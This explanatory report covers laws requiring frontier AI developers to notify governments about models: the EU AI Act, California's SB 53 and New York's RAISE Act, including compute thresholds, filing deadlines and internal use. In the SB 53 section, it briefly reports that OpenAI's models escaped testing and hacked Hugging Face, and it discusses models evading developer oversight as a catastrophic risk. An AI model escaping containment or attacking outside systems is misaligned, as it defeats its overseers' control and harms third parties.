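# Legal duties to notify governments before a frontier AI model is released

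## What a notice before release is, and why governments began to require one

A notice before release is a filing in which an AI developer tells a government that a model exists, or soon will, and provides some facts about it. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose this duty, or a similar one, on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

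The EU's AI Act requires providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Union's category for the most capable models, to notify the European Commission. The Act's duties for these providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. The largest developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Both this law and New York's define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

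As amended, New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

### What the developer knows at each stage

The case for any such duty starts from a gap in knowledge, and the gap changes shape as a model moves towards release.

Months before training begins, a company decides how large the model will be, how much data to train it on and which chips to use. It therefore knows roughly when training will start, how much it will cost and how much computation it will take. Outsiders can see a data centre being built, but they cannot tell from that which model the company will train there, or when.

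Training then runs for weeks or months and produces a set of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. During training, the company can see how fast the model is improving and how its early versions score on tests, and it knows how well it is guarding the weights against theft. People outside the company may not even know that the run has finished.

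Testing comes next, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model to find flaws and harmful abilities. The company's own testers can use a version without the safeguards customers will encounter, which lets them learn what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards block. An outsider who tests the finished product has access only to the version with safeguards.

Between testing and release, a company's staff use the model, sometimes for a long time, to write code or run experiments. The model can already cause harm at this stage, for instance if someone steals its weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, would have treated internal use the same way as release. A developer would have had to finish its risk assessment before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

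Release slightly narrows the gap between what the developer and outsiders know about a model. Users find faults that testing missed, and the developer learns about those faults from them. But the company can still keep the history of the model's development private unless a law requires disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, and how they test models before deployment.

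The timing of a notice limits what it can contain. A notice at the planning stage can give a date, an amount of computation and a security plan, but no test results, because there is nothing yet to test. A notice at release can include test results, but by then staff may have used the model for months, and the launch is the main thing officials can still influence. A government that wants both kinds of information has to require more than one filing.

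### Notice, report, registration and approval

Suppose a company finishes testing a model on a Monday and wants to release it on the Friday.

If the law requires a notice, the company sends certain facts to an authority and can then release the model as planned, even if no one there has read them. If the law requires a public report, the company posts a document on its website, where anyone can read it. Because rivals and criminals can read it too, the company has reason to leave out the most sensitive findings. A registration duty puts the company or the model on an official list. Operating without being listed may be unlawful, but the official who keeps the list checks only that the form is complete, not that the model is safe. Of these instruments, only an approval, or licence, takes the release decision away from the company, because release is unlawful until an official agrees to it.

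Actual laws mix them. SB 53 pairs a public report with confidential filings, and the RAISE Act adds a form of registration. Lawmakers can also impose stricter rules than a notice without requiring approval. A waiting period forbids release for a fixed time after the notice, then allows it unless the authority intervenes. None of the three laws has one. Lawmakers can also prohibit dangerous releases without requiring government review beforehand. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, which meant mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's Attorney General could have sued afterwards if they got it wrong.

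Licensing has had serious advocates, including in the industry. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. *Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

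### Why lawmakers count operations

A duty to notify needs a trigger, a fact about the model that determines whether the duty applies. All three laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, and the European Union presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25. Policy writers often confuse these totals with operations per second, which measure a machine's speed. CSIS, for example, describes the thresholds as per-second figures.

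Engineers can estimate the total with a short formula. For the kind of neural network behind today's language models, training compute is roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does for each token. One multiplication and one addition carry the token through the network, and about four more operations work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 34 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American line.

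Training time can also be estimated from the hardware. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which first put the figure of 10^26 operations into American policy, also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical peak, so they would more realistically take three to five weeks.

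Counting operations still requires conventions, because without them two companies could do identical work and report totals that differ by a factor of two. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule with such conventions in September 2024, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, although chips often perform both in a single step. It would also count fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model after its main run, as part of training.

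Compute appealed to lawmakers because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, since it must reserve and pay for the chips. The abilities that worry governments, such as help with biological weapons or the discovery of software flaws, show up only when somebody tests the trained model, and any harm the model does comes later still. The Commerce proposal relied on this advance knowledge of compute by requiring companies to report, every quarter, any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the following six months. A filing due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. A trigger based on test results could not have applied to training runs that were still only planned.

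Compute thresholds also keep small developers out of scope with little argument over who counts as small. The department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It also estimated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

Nobody involved claimed that the number of operations used to train a model measures its danger. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised policymakers to keep the ability to replace both the number and the metric. There is a separate dispute over how badly compute thresholds fail when small models turn out to be dangerous.

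### The executive order of 2023 and the veto of 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. These were broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Throughout a model's life, companies had to report their current and planned training, the security around it, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to share red-team results, including any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and whether the model could replicate itself.

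The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that allows the president to demand information from industry for national defence. This shaped the reasons the government gave. In its 2024 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department explained that officials could not decide whether to act without knowing how many companies were building such models, how reliably the models behaved, how well the companies protected them, and what a foreign adversary might do with them. This argument for informing the government does not depend on informing the public, and the department promised to treat everything it received as confidential.

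The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. A rule it proposed that September would have made the reporting permanent. After each quarterly notification, the department would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered. The proposed rule did not let officials stop a training run, so it too required a notice in the strict sense.

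On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, *Executive Order 14148* (Trump, 2025) revoked Biden's order as one entry in a list of 78. This removed the instruction that the proposed rule would have carried out. According to CSIS, the order's threshold of 10^26 is still the reference point for most state bills, and it also served as a benchmark for the Europeans who were negotiating the AI Act around the time Biden issued the order.

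Meanwhile, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, at the end of August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, along with some large fine-tuned versions of them. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version of the protocol, and send that version to the Attorney General. Before using the model internally or releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen changes to the thresholds.

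Even SB 1047 did not require developers to file their risk assessments in advance. Developers had up to 30 days after a model's first use or release to submit the signed statement describing the harms it might cause. The bill emphasized what developers had to do before release more than what they had to tell the state by then.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were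 heading.

A later committee analysis from the California Assembly pointed out that waiting for stronger evidence, as that last demand would require, could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. Developers also hold much of the evidence. A duty to disclose helps with both problems because it produces information without first settling how dangerous the models are. Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended a similar approach under the motto "trust but verify", though they endorsed no particular bill.

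SB 53, from the same senator, Scott Wiener, followed within months. The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis written shortly before the bill passed, describes it as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised a year earlier, but added a revenue test of $500 million a year that reserves the heavier duties for the largest companies.

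## The European Union's notice to the Commission

Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, unless the provider proves otherwise. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the company has no office in Europe.

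The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies still have to plan around them because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The duty to notify the Commission applies only to general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather does not count, even if it took ten times as many operations to train. Models built for biology may not count either. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues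 that the Act seems unable to cover ESM3, a biology model, because the statute is ambiguous and the guidelines interpret it narrowly.

### When the two weeks begin

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words can bring the notice forward by months because companies plan their compute in advance, as Recital 112 explains in the Act's preamble.

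Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider estimates the model's total training compute before the main training run starts, with a permitted error of 30%. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission once it knows that the total will exceed the threshold.

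Suppose a company decides on 2 January to train a model using 4 × 10^25 operations, trains it from February to May and releases it in September. Its notice is due by 16 January, about eight months before release. If the company had instead planned to use 8 × 10^24 operations, it would not have had to give notice in January. But if it then decided in June on extra training that would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, the two-week notice period would start in June.

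The Commission expects a provider to give notice before training ends if it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A company that has reserved the chips and fixed the size of the run clearly meets that test, but one that is still choosing between a smaller and a larger run can argue that it does not yet know whether its model will cross the threshold.

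A company must file its notice within two weeks, but Article 52 does not require it to wait before releasing the model. A company that discovered late that it had crossed the threshold could notify the Commission and release the model on the same day without breaching the article.

The Commission reads the trigger more narrowly than the wording of the Act might suggest. Article 52 refers to models with high-impact capabilities, without limiting how those capabilities are established. But the Commission says in its guidelines that only crossing a compute threshold triggers the duty until it adopts further benchmarks in a delegated act, a type of rule it can issue without reopening the law. On this reading, a company that trains an exceptionally capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations owes no notice. The summary accompanying the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision,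 describes the duty more loosely, as arising when a model meets the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities". The summary has no legal force, and the guidelines are more carefully considered.

A company that modifies another company's model can also have to notify the Commission. The Commission treats it as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For example, if the original was a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that uses more than 2 × 10^25 operations to modify it has to notify. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach the one-third threshold.

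The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected companies to give notice within two weeks of that date for models they were already training or planning. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that changed other parts of the Act in July 2026, appears not to have changed the notice. The European Commission's online text of Article 52 reflects the law as of 27 July 2026 and has none of the labels that mark passages the Omnibus added or amended. The Commission's earlier summary of its proposed changes does not include the notice either, though it does include a plan to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more oversight of the products built on them.

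### What goes in the notice, and how to contest the category

Article 52 requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In practice, the Commission wants the estimated compute, to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25), and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure filing platform.

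A provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the category. The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, even though it used a lot of compute. The provider should support this with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that is relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and techniques, and the tools it will use. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so performance that would have put a model in the category one year may not do so a few years later.

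Oddly, the Commission learns much more about what a model can do when the provider thinks the model is unremarkable and contests its classification. A provider that accepts the classification files only a number and a method.

There is also a dispute about what a provider has to disprove. The Act defines systemic risk separately from high-impact capabilities. The risk must be specific to those capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market through either the model's reach or harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model should count as systemically risky only if it meets this definition as well as having high-impact capabilities. Otherwise, the paper argues, any model near the frontier would count, even one with near-perfect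 guardrails that posed no such risk in practice.

The Commission accepts that a provider may argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but the provider cannot base that argument on safeguards, whether in place or planned. In the Commission's view, the risk still exists and the provider still has to manage it. That seems right for a notice that may be due before training starts, when the provider could only promise safeguards. If the Commission accepted promises, the companies with the most dangerous models would have a strong incentive to make them.

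Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission then rejects the arguments, the model counts as having been in the category since it first met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially or turn out to have been wrong.

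### Models the Commission designates, and the list it owes the public

For capable models below 10^25 operations, the Act relies on the Commission to act first. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, its group of independent expert advisers. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's annotated copy of the rules, lists criteria besides compute: the quality and size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission notifies it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

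The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

Designation depends on the Commission finding out about the model in some other way. That is easiest for a popular product, since anyone can see its users and capabilities. A small, specialised model that a few customers use under contract would be much harder to notice.

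Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one, and its page on how to file a notice does not mention a list. Without a public list, outsiders cannot tell from official sources which models the Commission considers systemic-risk, or check whether a particular company has notified the Commission.

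### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers of systemic-risk models have other duties besides the notice. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It leaves the details to a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with input from around a thousand participants, and the final version came out in July 2025.

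The code's transparency chapter covers general-purpose models more widely, and its paperwork mostly stays with the company. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model and keep it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office has to ask to see the form. Under the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, each request must give a legal basis and cover only what the office strictly needs.

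The safety and security chapter is the part that produces filings. It applies only to systemic-risk models and requires two documents.

The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how the company assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. A signatory must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52, and give the AI Office access to it within five business days after that. If the company notifies the Commission before training a model, the framework should therefore exist well before the model does.

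The second is a model report, which covers one model and is due by the time the provider places that model on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report first. The report sets out the safeguards, the results of the risk assessment, and facts that outsiders could not otherwise learn. It must describe how the provider has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. It must also outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months.

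Under the chapter, signatories also agree not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment does not require the AI Office's approval.

In August 2025, the Commission announced the first signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

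A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act, including the duty to notify. It has to explain to the AI Office how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and the Commission has warned that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The code's deadlines do not bind it. It must still send the Commission its compute estimate within two weeks, but the Act sets no fixed date for submitting a report on what the model can do.

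### Models that stay inside the company

One of the harder questions about the Act is whether a company must notify the Commission if it trains a model with 10^26 operations, lets its engineers use it for a year to write code and train its successor, and never sells it. This case is realistic for at least part of that year, since GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

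A company has a decent argument, based on the text of the AI Act, that it does not have to notify the Commission about a model it has not placed on the market. Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems, the usable products that companies build around models, it also covers "putting into service", which includes first use by the provider itself, but it has no such wording for models. Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

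But these exemptions cannot be complete, because a provider could hardly have to notify before the end of training if its duties began only at release. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, states that some duties, including the notice, apply during the development of models that the provider intends to place on the market. The argument about internal use therefore hardly affects when the notice is due for a company that plans a release, but it matters for one that intends to keep its model to itself or has not decided.

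Recital 97 is the main text on that case, and it can support either side. One sentence exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The next sentence provides that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital then excludes models that companies use before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Article 3(63) does not contain the word "sole". If that word limits the exclusion, a company that also uses its unreleased model for legal drafting or recruitment could lose it.

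In its questions and answers, the Commission read these sentences together and concluded that the exemption for internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. The later guidelines are less clear. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the Union, but they do not repeat the conclusion about systemic-risk models. A company could also object that the word "always" does not apply to research models, because Article 3(63) excludes them from the definition of a general-purpose model, and only a general-purpose model can be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

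Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers internal use. Engineers rarely work with a model's weights alone. They connect the model to an interface, code repositories and other tools, which together form an AI system. When the company makes that system available to its own staff in the Union, it puts the system into service. Under Recital 97, a model inside its provider's own system counts as placed on the market once the system goes into service. On this reading, the model comes under the Act when staff start using it this way, even if no customer ever does.

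Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" could include use in the provider's own business. He admits that this strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. But he argues that if internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were exempt, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but miss the most capable ones.

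The argument from system integration is the best of these, but it relies heavily on Recital 97. Courts can use recitals to clarify an article, but not to depart from it. Pistillo himself applies that rule to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer, and a company could apply it against his use of Recital 97. Geography is also a problem, because "putting into service" means supply for own use "in the Union", and a company based in California might keep the model from its European staff. Pistillo points to another provision, which covers systems abroad whose output is used in the Union, such as research results shared with a European office. An American company could avoid that provision too by keeping the results out of the Union.

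Even on Pistillo's reading, Article 2(6) would still exempt models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Scholars disagree on whether using a model to build better models counts as scientific research. Pistillo thinks that it mostly does not, and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product development. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study how models go wrong would be exempt, but one that helps to train the company's next product would not. Other scholars look instead to EU data protection law, under which scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that definition, far more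 internal use would be exempt.

When Pistillo wrote at the end of 2025, it was still unclear whether the EU's rules covered models in internal use. A company could avoid the question by notifying the Commission, which takes little effort. The greater burden would come from accepting that Article 55 also applies, since the company would then have to assess and reduce risk while the model is in internal use. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so its developers do not face this question.

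### What the Commission learns from a notice

A provider that accepts its classification can satisfy Article 52 by identifying the model, giving its compute and explaining the estimate. It need not include a release date, a description of how it protects the weights or the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities. Signatories of the Code of Practice provide test results in the model report, at about the time of release. In the example of the company that settled its plans in January, the Commission might therefore know for about eight months that a large model was coming, without learning anything from the notice about what the model could do.

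The AI Office tries to fill the interval by talking to companies, and the European Commission's guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with providers, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and would use its formal powers if they fall short. Those powers now include demanding information and evaluating models, so a notice with little detail can still be useful if it identifies whom officials should ask.

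A notice may also cover several releases, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same large training run as a single model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, further work by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. The provider must keep assessing risks throughout, and signatories to the code must keep the AI Office informed. But if a company spends a year making one model much better at finding software flaws and releases several versions along the way, it does not appear to owe a second notice under Article 52 for any of them.

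## California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to send confidential summaries on internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The summaries are due on a regular schedule, whether or not a release is coming.

Companies must publish the Act's other filing, the transparency report, only when they release a model, so they never have to publish one for a model they don't release. Unlike EU law, SB 53 does not require companies to give notice that they are training, or plan to train, a large model.

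### Which companies and which risks the Act covers

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. It does not have to tell anyone that it has become one. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good results) and other material changes, so a model can pass the threshold months after its main training run.

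The $500 million revenue test for a "large" frontier developer counts the whole corporate group's revenue for the previous calendar year. A laboratory with no income therefore counts as large if a company with enough revenue controls it. An independent start-up with revenue below the threshold could train an equally capable model without taking on the heavier duties. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

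Both filings are about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
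- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage. It also excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

The condition about human oversight narrows the definition considerably. In July 2025, the bill still covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The enacted text has no equivalent of "assist". If a model lets hackers do a month's work in a day, the risk appears to fall outside the definition as long as the hackers supervise the model.

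### What the transparency report contains

A developer must publish the report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It can therefore release the two together, in which case the public has no time to read the report before the model is released.

Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include giving outsiders the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to a testing firm without publishing a report, but it must publish one if it offers a preview to ten paying customers.

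Every frontier developer's report must give the company's website and a way to contact the company, as well as the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these facts concerns catastrophic risk, and most companies would publish them anyway to attract customers.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further things:

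- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its frontier AI framework, the public document in which it describes how it handles such risks
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The developer can put this information in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The developer does not have to state how much compute it used, when training ended or how long its staff had been using the model before release.

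Developers also help determine when an updated model needs a new report, because the Act sets no test for whether a modification is substantial enough. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides this. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so they do not have to publish any criterion.

### What the internal-use summary covers

One sentence in section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to file with Cal OES summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. Almost every part of that sentence gives the developer some discretion.

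The words "any assessment" cover every existing assessment, whoever carried it out, but do not require a company to make one. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise, and the sentence does not require it to say so. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, describes an unconditional duty to file every three months, which is stricter than the text.

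A company might also try to leave out assessments that found little danger, but its argument would be weak. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the company could argue that an assessment that found no material risk was not an assessment of catastrophic risk. But assessments of a risk often find that it is absent, and the section that sets up the filing system refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which covers negative results too.

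The Act does not define internal use, so it is harder to settle what the term covers. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, distinguished using a model from training or evaluating it, but SB 53 does not. Whether an assessment of how a model might behave during a test belongs in an internal-use summary therefore depends on whether testing is a kind of use. This became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it.

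The summary may also leave out the risk of theft. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but the summary covers only risk from internal use. A company that studies what would happen if a foreign government stole an unreleased model's weights from its servers is studying a risk from storage, so it has a reasonable case for leaving the study out.

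The Act does not specify what an internal-use summary must contain. An incident report to the same office must include a date, a description and the reasons the event qualifies, but a summary does not have to name the model. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That rule helps if a company describes a serious risk as small, but it is less useful if the summary is just short and vague.

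Finally, the developer must file every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule. It could object to a yearly schedule as unreasonable, but only a court could settle the dispute, in a case brought by the Attorney General. The provision also calls for "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear whether this means updates to the schedule or to the summaries.

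Even under the standard schedule, a company can release a model before its next summary is due. If it files a summary on 31 March, gives its engineers a new model on 5 April and releases that model on 20 June, its next summary is due at the end of June, ten days after the release.

### Whether a developer has to make an assessment

Any duty under SB 53 for a company to assess the risks of using its own models comes through the frontier AI framework, as no provision directly orders such an assessment. The framework must cover ten subjects. One is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its oversight mechanisms. Another is how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The Act does not define "extensively".

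The developer must then comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. Suppose a framework requires the developer to assess every new model before more than a hundred employees can use it. Skipping an assessment would break the law, and the developer would have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it carried out. But if the framework requires an assessment only when the developer considers one appropriate, the developer could go a year without one, and the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation.

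It is less clear whether a framework could rule out assessments of internal use entirely. A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (11 September 2025), suggests that it could, because it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. But the enacted text requires a developer to describe how it approaches the subject, not whether it does, and tells courts to interpret the Act liberally in light of its purposes. A framework with no process for assessing internal use would probably break the law, but one with a thin process probably would not, because the Act doesn't set a minimum frequency or level of thoroughness for assessments.

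A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its rules for internal use and follow the new ones for up to a month before outsiders found out.

### Cal OES, its portal and its powers

Cal OES is better known for coordinating the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on an online forum, says the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body" for frontier AI. The Assembly's budget staff expected the work to cost the office perhaps a few million dollars a year, depending on how many people it hired, according to *SB 53* (2025), a California Legislature analysis for the Assembly's floor debate.

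The office had no official reporting system in early 2026, when the law took effect, and gave companies interim contact details, Mondaq noted. By August it had a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which appears on the pages of the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's coordinator for cybersecurity. Developers can use the portal to send internal-use summaries and reports of critical safety incidents, and members of the public can also report incidents there. Companies post transparency reports on their own websites and do not have to send the state a copy.

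Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on the summaries it received in 2026 or named the companies that sent them, and the law does not require it to. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but this need not cover internal-use summaries.

The Act also requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer and allows it to pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. For the summaries, the Act requires the office only to set up a confidential way of filing them, guard them against unauthorised access and limit them to staff with a specific need to know. It does not require anyone to read them, and it exempts them from California's public-records law. Even if an official reads a summary and finds it alarming, the Act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or delay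 a release. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state proposed further legislation in November 2026, including continuing oversight of developers.

Cal OES can also learn about an unreleased model from an incident report, though only after something has gone wrong. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and state in the report whether the incident was associated with internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

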